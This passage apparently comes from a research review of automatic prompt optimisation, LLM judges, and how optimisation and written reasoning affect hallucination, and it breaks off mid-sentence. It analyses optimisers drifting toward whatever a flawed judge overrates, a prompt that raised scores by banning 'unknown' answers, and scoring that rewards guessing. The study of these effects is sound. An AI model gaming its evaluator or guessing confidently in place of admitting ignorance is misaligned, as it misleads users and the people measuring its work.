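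In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether written feedback works like a gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. APO and its successors treat written criticism as the equivalent for prompts. If the comparison holds, false criticism should make the prompt worse. The researchers therefore replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones and ran the optimisation using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators.

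Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three. The proposed explanation is that optimisation mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning before answering or being concise enough to stay within the length limit, and that a model can pick these up from examples with wrong answers. Even after ten passes over wrongly labelled data, the model did not learn the wrong answers. The tests could have missed small effects, especially in the set-ups where the program selected among candidates, which had only five runs each.

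The data did help in some ways. Asking a model to rephrase the prompt, with no data, brought no significant improvement. Asking it to improve the prompt worked on the science questions and the arithmetic, but methods that used the model's outputs often did better. On the logic puzzles, leaving out the answers hurt performance, but giving wrong answers did not. These results suggest that feedback is useful, but that the program doesn't learn from the content of each correction.

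Melcer and colleagues then asked whether selection sometimes helps because it protects against bad rewrites or because it gives the program more chances to find a good one. On the logic puzzles, writing one new prompt at a time and accepting it only if it scored better gave no significant advantage over accepting every rewrite, but writing five and keeping the best did. So in that setting, the benefit came mainly from the extra chances.

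One of the best prompts for these puzzles succeeded because of a false instruction. The task is to work out which characters are telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer for a character is "unknown". The prompt's most effective section stated that the puzzles always have definite answers and that a temptation to answer "unknown" was a sign to reason further. The researchers traced this error to an LLM critic that had wrongly marked a puzzle as fully solvable. Claude's "unknown" answers were usually wrong, so an instruction that in effect banned them raised the score.

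They tested a method that resembles PromptWizard's critique and rewriting, but not PromptWizard itself. In Agarwal and colleagues' own ablation, removing critique and rewriting lowered scores by 4.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on Ethos, so these steps seem to contribute something there. However, the ablation had no control that used the calls saved by removing those steps to try more prompts.

Optimisation may also bring no gain over a simple prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* compared four approaches using GPT-4o-mini on six datasets, with 200 test questions each. The unoptimised instruction averaged 74.5%. An optimiser modelled on that of Ye and colleagues averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, depending on how many examples it learned from. Adding fixed examples to the prompt raised the average to 77.8%, and choosing the five examples most similar to each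 question raised it to 78.3%. The difference between the best and second-best approaches was not statistically significant on any dataset.

The optimiser had little chance to succeed in that study, partly because it ran for only three rounds. The starting prompts also asked for answers without explanation, and the optimiser had to preserve the output format, so it could hardly discover "think step by step", which has produced some of the largest gains elsewhere. The result is better evidence that optimisation isn't automatically worthwhile than of what it can do at its best.

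Rival optimisers also get similar results, which fits the sceptical view. *PrefPO* (2026) introduces an optimiser that learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs. It averaged 0.875 over nine tasks, compared with 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA. Perhaps most of the improvement comes from the step they share, writing candidate prompts and keeping the good ones. But all three may have come close to the best the model could do on those tasks.

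### A final check outside the model

Both sides of that argument measure success by the score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) asks whether the score is reliable when a language model assigns it. Wahi ran prompt optimisation for months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review, and listed eleven ways the evaluation failed.

The argument begins with the difference between using a flawed judge once and optimising against it. A single wrong grade affects one result, but an optimiser tries many changes and keeps whatever scores well. If the judge consistently overrates a certain style, the search will drift towards that style. This happens without anyone intending it, because raising the judge's score is sometimes easier than doing the task better. Wahi also found that rewriting the judge's instructions barely improved it, and concludes that its role in the system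 has to change, with the judge "demoted from oracle to advisor".

Wahi gives the rule for accepting a change as a formula. Let *S* be the current prompt and *p* a proposed change. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check and 0 if it fails any. *T*(*p*) is 1 if an LLM judge approves of the change. *R* is the share of training cases that the system passes. The program applies the change only if

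*M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1,

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* with *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

The judge can therefore block a change but can't force one through. The mechanical checks are ordinary code that limits the number of edits and new examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt's required output format is unchanged. The second condition reversed six changes that the judge had approved.

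Wahi also uses three separate models to diagnose failures, draft the change and judge it, and none of them can apply the change or see the held-out cases. PromptWizard uses one model for all of its roles, and no later step can reject a bad example once the ValidateComponent has approved it. Under Wahi's rule, that approval would only be advisory, and the last rewrite of the instruction would have to be scored before anyone used it. GEPA comes closer to meeting this rule, at least when ordinary code marks the answers, because it reruns the batch after every rewrite.

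In the leave tool, a mechanical check could require every synthetic example to quote the handbook rule it applies, and use a plain text search to confirm that the quotation is in the handbook. An example that quoted a limit of seven days would fail, however convincing its reasoning. The check would miss an example that quoted the five-day limit correctly but misapplied it, though a language model could help find such mistakes.

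Wahi argues for keeping LLM judges on the grounds that no mechanical rule can decide whether an instruction generalises or merely memorises a training case, and that no other method can assess meaning at scale. This leaves a gap in the proposal, because an LLM judge also decides whether each case passes in the contracts tasks with free-form answers. There, *R* also depends on a model, so the final check is only partly independent of language models.

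The evidence is a report from practice, not a controlled comparison. Wahi used models from one family, most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the system isn't public. Nobody has yet run the same optimisation with and without the mechanical checks to measure how much they improve the result. A stronger argument for the checks is that they add almost nothing to the computation a run already needs, so they would be worth having even if they seldom caught anything. In one run with full records, diagnosing failures, drafting changes and judging them took about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while running the tests took about 45 million.

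Wahi's proposal concerns changes to prompts, so it falls mostly under selection scoring, but the same kind of text search could also be used for answer verification.

### Where the views part

The disagreement matters most for hallucination because nearly all the results above measure how often a model answers correctly, not how often it invents an answer. Supporters of guided rewriting can reasonably expect a model that gets more answers right to invent less, but the logic-puzzle prompt raised accuracy by discouraging the model from saying it didn't know. In the leave tool, a similar instruction would encourage the model to answer even when the handbook doesn't contain the answer, and it would raise the score on a test set made up only of answerable questions.

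People also disagree about the value of written reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues treat the reasoning steps as content that needs validating, and their results suggest that written reasoning contributes a lot to accuracy on maths problems. If Melcer and colleagues are right that prompts mostly teach general habits, an example might work simply by showing the model that it should reason. A mistake in the example's steps might then do little harm to the score, which would make the score a poor way to detect bad reasoning.

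PromptWizard is built on the assumption that a model can usefully check work it has just produced. Wahi would accept such a check as an opinion, but not as grounds for approval. Chen's control has no critic and still matches GEPA on average, so it is unclear how much criticism by a model adds. None of these studies directly tested whether a model can find a false step in an example, so that question remains open.

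Sceptics also worry that a prompt's selection score may partly reflect luck. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found average gains of 7.9 points on the tasks used for selection and 5.2 on held-out tests. Chen's control had a much larger gap on IFBench, where the winning prompt scored 96.7% in selection and 51.5% in the test. A held-out test corrects for this luck, but not for a judge that makes the same mistake on every set of tasks, which is Wahi's main concern.

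Finally, benchmark gains may not carry over to real work. Some results are encouraging. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), optimisation raised the accuracy of one automated grader of support conversations from 58% with a hand-written prompt to 73%. But such a grader, like a benchmark, has a fixed set of right answers, whereas employees who ask about leave will raise cases that are not in the test set, and the handbook will sometimes have no answer. Most of the experiments also used small models or models that are now old, and PromptWizard's results on GSM8K suggest that stronger models have less to gain.

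## Does higher accuracy mean fewer invented statements?

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. If it never declines, each percentage point gained in accuracy reduces wrong answers by one point. This is probably what happened when PromptWizard raised scores on GSM8K, since every problem there has an answer and models rarely refuse to attempt school arithmetic. But if a model sometimes declines, accuracy and wrong answers can both rise when it declines less often.

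Few optimisers allow for this, because they usually maximise only accuracy or a similar score. Agarwal and colleagues state that PromptWizard's goal is to "maximize task accuracy". They report only accuracy on their 45 main tasks, and they don't count invented statements there or on the medical and hate-speech datasets in their smaller experiments.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. A specific guess such as "30 September" might earn the point, while the more honest "some time in autumn" would not.

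Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It knows the answers to 70, and a guess at any of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. An optimiser compares two prompts. With the first, the model guesses whenever it is unsure, so on average it gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, with 24 false answers. With the second, it says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70, with no false answers. An optimiser that maximises accuracy keeps the first prompt.

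If each false answer costs a point, the first prompt scores 76 − 24 = 52 and the second still scores 70, so the optimiser keeps the second. A smaller penalty might not be enough. At a fifth of a point per false answer, the first prompt, which guesses, still scores higher, by 71.2 to 70. At a quarter of a point, the two prompts tie.

Kalai and colleagues prove in general that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Declining always scores zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected mark.

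Better wording can't easily turn those 30 guesses into knowledge. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A prompt can supply a missing fact, as the handbook does in the leave tool. Otherwise, it can mainly affect whether the model guesses. The researchers don't think hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to any others would never hallucinate.

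They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is BIG-Bench Hard, which supplies 23 of PromptWizard's 45 tasks. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use a language model for at least some of the marking, which further encourages guessing because the model may accept a wrong answer as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of a similar list of benchmarks.

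### How PromptWizard handles "I don't know"

PromptWizard's design discourages declining to answer at two points. The first is the test on five training items, which a candidate instruction passes only if it scores above 0.5. Suppose the model knows two of the five answers. An instruction that leads it to decline the other three scores 0.4, and the program discards it. If the instruction leads the model to guess instead, with the same 20% chance of being right each time, at least one guess will be right about half the time, and the instruction will pass.

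The program again discourages the model from declining to answer when it turns the model's failures into examples, because it counts "I don't know" as a failure, just like an invented answer. If the prompt contains only questions with definite answers, the model may also learn that there is always an answer to give.

The published GSM8K instruction includes the sentence "Make assumptions when information is not explicitly provided." The user's starting instruction had no such sentence, so the model added it in a rewrite. The advice is sensible for school maths, where the solver of the problem about Tim's cycling, for example, has to assume that he takes only one long ride each weekend. In the leave tool, it would encourage the model to invent rules like the one about sick days.

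The PubMedQA prompt has a similar problem. Its note on the output format allows "yes", "no" or "maybe", but the optimised instruction specifies "Yes" or "No", and the answer in all five synthetic examples is "yes". If "maybe" is seldom the right answer in the dataset, dropping it lowers accuracy only slightly, but it might do much more harm to a doctor with a question that the evidence can't settle.

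PromptWizard's prompts are evidence of an incentive to guess, but they don't prove that models guessed more often. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how often the models declined to answer before or after optimisation.

### Hallucination rates after optimisation

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *POaaS* by measuring hallucination with prompts from PromptWizard, EvoPrompt and OPRO. They were interested in small models that run on phones and similar devices, so they used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions using prompts it had built itself.

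They measured accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and a set of common-sense questions. To measure hallucination, they took 500 questions from each of three datasets made for that purpose (HaluEval, HalluLens and FActScore). GPT-5 then labelled each answer as hallucinated or not, using the dataset's reference material where it existed.

The table also includes their own method, POaaS, which edits each user's question instead of searching for one long prompt.

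| Method | Accuracy, 3B (%) | Answers without hallucination, 3B (%) | Accuracy, 8B (%) | Answers without hallucination, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 63.7 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 51.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 59.8 | 43.6 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| OPRO | 57.5 | 42.7 | 63.5 | 49.8 |
| PromptWizard | 48.8 | 41.3 | 54.9 | 48.1 |
| POaaS | 66.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 | 53.3 |

All three optimisers increased hallucination, and PromptWizard increased it most. The differences are fairly small. On HaluEval, PromptWizard's prompt lowered the 3B model's score by 3 percentage points, or 15 answers out of 500, which could be chance. But scores fell in all 18 comparisons (three optimisers, three datasets and two models). The comparisons share questions and baselines, so they aren't independent, but such a consistent fall is still unlikely to be chance.

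Accuracy and freedom from hallucination fell together, and the five methods rank in the same order on both measures. The results therefore don't show the trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe, in which accuracy rises because the model guesses more. The simplest explanation is that small models write poor prompts. Agarwal and colleagues had already found that an 8B model struggled as a prompt builder, so the result is weak evidence of how PromptWizard performs with a strong model.

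The largest fall in accuracy may also be partly due to answers that were cut off or that the marking script missed. PromptWizard lowered the 3B model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 42.2% to 10.4%. Many of those questions offer only a few options, so random guessing should beat 10%. The prompts ask for long step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers capped each reply at 512 tokens, so many replies may have ended before the answer or stated it in a form the script didn't recognise.

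Prompt length doesn't fully explain the ranking either. PromptWizard added an average of 3,520 tokens to the prompt, but EvoPrompt added 4,180 and did less harm.

POaaS adds only 48 tokens on average. It first uses simple rules to estimate whether the user's question has typos, is awkwardly written or lacks information. If the question is already clear, POaaS leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it can correct typos, rephrase the question or add up to three short facts, and it rejects edits that change the wording too much. This takes about a second per question.

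POaaS had an advantage over the other optimisers because it used versions of the small model fine-tuned separately for correcting, rephrasing and adding facts, while the others had to use the ordinary model for everything. The source of its gain on hallucination is also unclear. The researchers describe their ablation as covering all six datasets, but its baselines match the averages for the three accuracy tasks. Without the added facts, the 3B model's accuracy gain fell from 2.3 points to 0.5, but the paper gives no matching figure for hallucination. The missing figure matters because a model writes the added facts, and a false one would give the answering model a false premise.

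A low hallucination rate can mislead if it is the only measure. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, and an optimiser that only minimises hallucination could choose a prompt that produces this behaviour. Shim and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy, though on different questions.

### What a 90% win rate measures

Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *CPR*, report a win rate of over 90% for Curative Prompt Refinement, a method they present as reducing hallucination. It also edits the user's question, using a fine-tuned small model to correct the grammar, rephrase unclear wording and add short descriptions of the subject. The researchers had one model answer 8,000 badly formed search queries before and after editing, then had GPT-3 judge the answers.

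The win rate is how often the judge preferred the answer to the edited query. It doesn't count false statements. An answer can win because it is more relevant or more detailed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If a judge model has the same bias, it could rate a confident but invented answer above one that admits uncertainty.

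CPR's other results suggest that hallucination explains only part of the win rate. The judge also gave each answer a "Hallucination Index" from 0 (no invented content) to 1 (entirely invented). GPT-3.5 averaged only 0.16 on the unedited queries, so most of its answers probably contained little invention to remove, yet the best version of CPR won 96% of the comparisons. It lowered GPT-3.5's average to 0.04 and Llama-2's from 0.51 to 0.13.

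These are large reductions, and the index is more relevant to hallucination than the win rate. But the researchers don't mention giving GPT-3 any reference answers, so as the judge it apparently had to recognise invented statements from its own knowledge. The results table also has unexplained zeros for two of the small models. Taken literally, they would mean that GPT-3.5's answers contained no hallucinations and had no quality.

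CPR selects its descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A false description can have perplexity as low as that of a true one.

CPR worked best when combined with SelfCheckGPT, which checks finished answers for hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The idea is that invented details tend to vary. On the worst-formed queries, the index was 0.37 with SelfCheckGPT alone, 0.23 with the better of two versions of CPR, and 0.05 with both. The same judge produced all these scores, so they have the same weaknesses. Even so, the result is a reason to combine better prompts with answer verification.

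### Claims without a measure of hallucination

Some papers claim to reduce hallucination but measure something else. In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model use code to guide its reasoning through a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. They report scores above 95% in several tests and treat this as a large reduction in hallucination.

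Their measure is HIT@K, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the model's top K answers. HIT@1 is ordinary accuracy, with the same incentive to guess. HIT@5 is more lenient, because a question counts as a success even if four of the model's five answers are wrong.

The reported scores are also inconsistent with the metric's definition. On WebQSP, a set of questions collected from the web, adding code raised HIT@1 from 82.4% to 99.3%, but HIT@5 was only 95.3%. An answer in first place is also in the top five, so HIT@5 can't be lower than HIT@1. The same error appears on all five datasets in the paper's main comparison. Until Hao and colleagues explain this, the results are weak evidence even about accuracy.

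Murthy, Zhu and colleagues (2025) include a guide to prompt writing at the end of *Promptomatix*, their paper on Salesforce's optimiser. They write that telling a model to express uncertainty can reduce false confidence by 15–30%, and that asking it to verify its reasoning can catch 30–40% of logical errors. They cite no source for either range, and their experiments test neither.

Those experiments used GPT-3.5 on five datasets. The researchers scored maths answers by exact match, classification by a standard accuracy measure, and the rest by BertScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference text. BertScore detects inventions poorly because a sentence with one wrong name or date can still be very similar to the correct one. The SQuAD 2.0 dataset includes questions that the supplied passage can't answer, so the researchers could have counted how often the model made up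 an answer. Telling a model to express uncertainty is still reasonable advice, but a 15–30% improvement isn't a safe assumption.

### Adding calibration to the goal

An optimiser can also aim for better calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Good calibration helps guard against hallucination because software can then withhold answers below a chosen confidence level.

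The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and its correctness, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

In the example with 100 questions, suppose the model guesses at all 30 questions it doesn't know. If it reports 100% confidence in every answer, its Brier score is 0.24. If it reports 20% confidence in the guesses and 100% in the rest, its Brier score is 0.048. Accuracy is 76% in both cases, so an optimiser that measures only accuracy would score them equally. But in the second case, the software could withhold every answer with less than 50% confidence, and users would see 70 correct answers and no false ones.

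Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, built Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT), an optimiser that uses calibration both to revise prompts and to choose between them. RPT runs each prompt on the whole training set and collects a confidence figure from the model with every answer. A second model diagnoses each failure, including answers that were wrong but confident. RPT groups the diagnoses into recurring problems, then uses these and its reports on earlier prompts to guide the next rewrite. At the end, it chooses a prompt by a score that rewards task performance and penalises a high Brier score.

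The researchers used GPT-4.1 to answer the questions and compared RPT with a version of GEPA that received feedback on confidence but still selected prompts mainly by task performance. With GPT-5 writing the prompts, RPT raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 55.5% to 68.4% and cut the Brier score from 0.438 to 0.241. GEPA raised accuracy from 57.6% to 66.8% and cut the score from 0.410 to 0.296. RPT also did better than GEPA on both measures on a maths benchmark and a set of financial calculations.

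Much of that improvement in the Brier score comes from answering more questions correctly. A model that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers. At 55.5% accuracy that score would be 0.445, almost exactly GPT-4.1's starting score on HotpotQA. At 68.4% accuracy it would be 0.316, so the rise in accuracy could account for about two-thirds of RPT's improvement. The remaining drop, from 0.316 to 0.241, suggests that the model's confidence had become more informative. On the financial calculations, accuracy could account for about four-fifths of the improvement.

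RPT's advantage also depended on which model wrote the prompts. When either of the two Gemini models wrote them, GEPA had the better Brier score on HotpotQA, and when GPT-5 mini did, the two methods tied.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues didn't count hallucinations or test what happens when software withholds low-confidence answers. They warn that a model's stated confidence can change with the prompt and needs checking before anyone relies on it for important decisions. The company would have to confirm on held-out questions that the leave tool's answers with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten.

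### A score that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose a marking rule that an optimiser could use directly. The user first chooses a threshold *t*, the level of confidence above which the model should answer. In the notation of the optimiser's formula, the mark *f* for each question is then

- 1 if the answer is right,
- 0 if the model declines,
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) if the answer is wrong.

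If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average. This is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than the threshold *t*, so the model does best to answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and otherwise decline. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point per error, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0 removes the penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

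Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, much as some exams tell candidates how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. The prompt should therefore state the same threshold while the optimiser is selecting prompts and when the tool is in use. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a benchmark's penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. This is easier for a company optimising only the leave tool, because it knows who will use the tool and can estimate how much worse a false answer is than a referral to the personnel department.

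The rule works only if the model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning. Prompt optimisers normally work with models that have gone through both stages.

A high penalty also makes prompt selection less stable on a small set of questions. With a threshold of 0.9 and 20 questions, a prompt that gives 19 right answers and one wrong one scores 10. A prompt that gives 11 right answers and declines the other nine scores 11, so it is selected. That may be the right choice if the first prompt really gets one answer in 20 wrong, but a single error is weak evidence of that rate. The company would need more questions or a lower threshold.

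For tools that answer from a supplied text, adding test questions that the text can't answer may be a simpler way to solve much of this problem. Suppose the company tests two prompts on 20 questions, and the handbook covers only 15 of them. The first prompt always leads to an answer, and gets 14 of the 15 right. The second gets 13 right and declines the other two, so it scores lower on those questions. For the remaining five, the correct reply is that the handbook has no rule. The first prompt produces five invented answers and stays at 14, while the second produces five correct replies and reaches 18. Ordinary accuracy then favours the prompt that invents less.

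Neither change is enough for long answers, where a model can give the right number of days but add a made-up condition. These answers need each claim marked separately, which FActScore does by splitting an answer into single claims and checking each one against evidence. Shim and colleagues used FActScore's questions in the POaaS tests but had GPT-5 give each whole answer a single label. One false claim could therefore fail a long answer, which may be why the 3B model passed only 16.6% of the time without optimisation. An optimiser that used one label per answer might learn to keep answers short, whereas marking each claim would also give credit for the true ones.

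## Does written-out reasoning reduce errors or hide them?

Written reasoning usually makes a model's answers more accurate. It helps most with problems that take several steps, and less reliably with facts the model has to recall. It can also make the remaining errors more convincing to readers and harder for some error-checking programs to detect.

### How a chain of thought helps

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, computing each piece from the text so far, including what it has already written. Suppose an employee who started on 1 September has taken two days off and asks how many she can carry into next year. With a chain of thought, the leave tool can write that September to December is four months, which earns eight days, that subtracting the two taken leaves six, and that the handbook allows only five to be carried over. Each step is a small one from the step before,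 whereas without a chain the model has to get to "five" all at once.

An example with reasoning also gives the model a method to copy, such as applying the carry-over limit last. It leads the model to write a longer reply, so the model does more computation before it gives its answer.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested which of these effects matters. Reasoning chains more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, but made little difference or lowered scores on single-step problems. When the models wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary prompt, so extra length alone wasn't enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Style mattered much less, since chains by three different writers all beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

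At that time only models with around 100 billion parameters benefited, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. Smaller models can now benefit too. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) raised the MMLU score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 80.8% to 91.6% by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

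### Two PromptWizard results that disagree

Agarwal and colleagues report two ablations on GSM8K that give very different estimates of how much reasoning adds to accuracy. Removing reasoning from the full system lowers accuracy from 95.4% to 45.9%, a loss of 49.5 points. The second ablation adds one stage at a time, and reasoning, the last stage added, raises accuracy by only 7 points, from 88% to 95%.

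The most likely explanation is that the model still wrote out its steps in the 88% version but not in the 45.9% version. Removing the reasoning chains from the examples doesn't stop a model from reasoning if the instruction requires it, as the starting instruction for GSM8K did. PromptWizard's finished prompt for finding antonyms requires reasoning before the answer, while its prompt for picking out a word's second letter requires the letter alone. If the "no reasoning" version lost its request for steps, the model had to solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps. A score of 45.9% is plausible under that condition, and the drop to less than half resembles the gap that Wei and colleagues found.

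The examples themselves might also have discouraged reasoning, since five questions followed by bare numbers could lead a model to reply with a bare number. But this didn't happen in the second ablation, where adding synthetic examples without chains raised accuracy from 83% to 88%. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, bare examples also raised GPT-4o-mini's score on elementary maths, from 54.5% to between 58.5% and 62.5%. That prompt had already told the model not to explain its answers, though, so the examples had no reasoning to suppress.

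A different model or a fault in extracting the answers could account for part of the gap too.

If the first explanation is right, the 49.5 points measure the difference between reasoning and not reasoning, and the 7 points are closer to what PromptWizard's written chains add when the model would reason anyway. Most of the 49.5 points would then be achievable without an optimiser, since GPT-4 did almost as well with an ordinary few-shot prompt that included reasoning.

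On Ethos, the hate-speech dataset, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 89.4% to 87.6%, a difference of about 14 of the 799 test comments. Deciding whether a comment is hateful depends more on judgement than calculation, so there are few steps to write out. The leave tool would get both kinds of question. Counting the days someone has earned is like GSM8K, while deciding whether the handbook covers illness during a holiday is more like Ethos.

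### Calculation and recall

A chain of thought can help a model recall a fact it learned, but it can't supply one the model never learned, such as Kalai's birthday.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, which leaves their stored knowledge unchanged. On 1,000 short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right without reasoning and 27.9% with it. Most of these questions needed no intermediate steps, so the researchers looked for other explanations for the gain.

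One source of the improvement was the extra computation. Replacing the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, still raised accuracy to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so length mattered. This differs from the 2022 result with dots, perhaps because newer models have learned in training to use the extra length.

The other reason reasoning helped was that recalling related facts led the model to the right answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong king when it answered directly. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers turned reasoning off and supplied the list without the answer, the model again answered correctly.

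A model that recalls facts this way may invent some of them. Gekhman and colleagues had a second model with web search check each fact in the reasoning. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, that such a pattern is only an association. To measure the effect of a false fact, researchers would have to insert one and see what changed.

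Reasoning can also lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly without reasoning. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of the open model Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Right without reasoning (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Right with reasoning (%) |
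|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Reasoning helped on balance at every model size. But the 8-billion-parameter model gained only about 4 points overall, because reasoning led it to change about one in seven of its correct answers to wrong ones. In those cases, the reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

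Wang and colleagues call this "thinking-induced hallucination", which is probably too strong for some cases. A model sometimes changes its answer by chance when it answers the same question twice in the same mode. The marking also counted "I don't know" as wrong, so an answer marked wrong wasn't always invented. Their remedy is to train the model by comparing its reasoned answers with its direct ones. A prompt optimiser can't do this because it requires changing the model's weights.

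### Questions with no good answer

The leave tool is most likely to have trouble with questions that the handbook can't answer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested something similar by asking models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Any answer that treats the term as real counts as a hallucination.

The two reasoning models tested did worse than most of the others. When asked what an invented term means, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model made something up 67% of the time, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Qwen3 8B. But Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, had the highest rate, at 87%. The models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

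Changing the amount of reasoning in one model is a better test, and there the result went the other way. When Jung and Gonen raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium, its hallucination rate on the meaning of invented terms fell from 55% to 41%. On the date when a term originated, it fell from 55% to 31%. (At medium effort the model often ran out of space before answering, and the rates leave those cases out, so the true improvement may be smaller or larger.)

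The wording of the question mattered more than the reasoning. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-20B was wrong only 2% of the time when asked whether the term existed. Asking what the term means assumes that it exists, and the model tended to answer as if it did. An employee who asks the leave tool how to apply for a "study sabbatical" likewise assumes that such leave exists.

Reasoning can also change the kind of error a model makes. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The best-known papers in this field mostly appear at conferences, so the request was hard to meet, and the prompt gave the models no way to decline.

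| Result (% of 250 references) | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that openly breaks the journal rule | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Invented paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

With little or no reasoning, both models mostly broke the rule and named real conference papers. With more reasoning, they tried harder to follow it, sometimes by changing the facts. One model attributed a well-known NeurIPS paper to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers. This kind of reference is harder to catch than a wholly invented one because a search for the title finds a real paper.

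Reasoning raised the number of fully accurate references from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The increase in invented papers was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2.

Niimi concludes that a strict prompt needs to permit a non-answer, such as "I don't know". This matters for prompt optimisers because they tend to add rules. If an optimised instruction requires the leave tool to cite a handbook section in every answer, a model that reasons carefully about the instruction may attach a real section number to a rule the handbook doesn't contain. The instruction should therefore allow the answer "No section covers this", and one of the examples should show it.

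These experiments don't establish a general trade-off between reasoning and truthfulness. Yu and colleagues set out what would. Let Δ*R* be the change in a model's reasoning ability after one specific intervention, and Δ*F* the change in its factual reliability. A trade-off exists if

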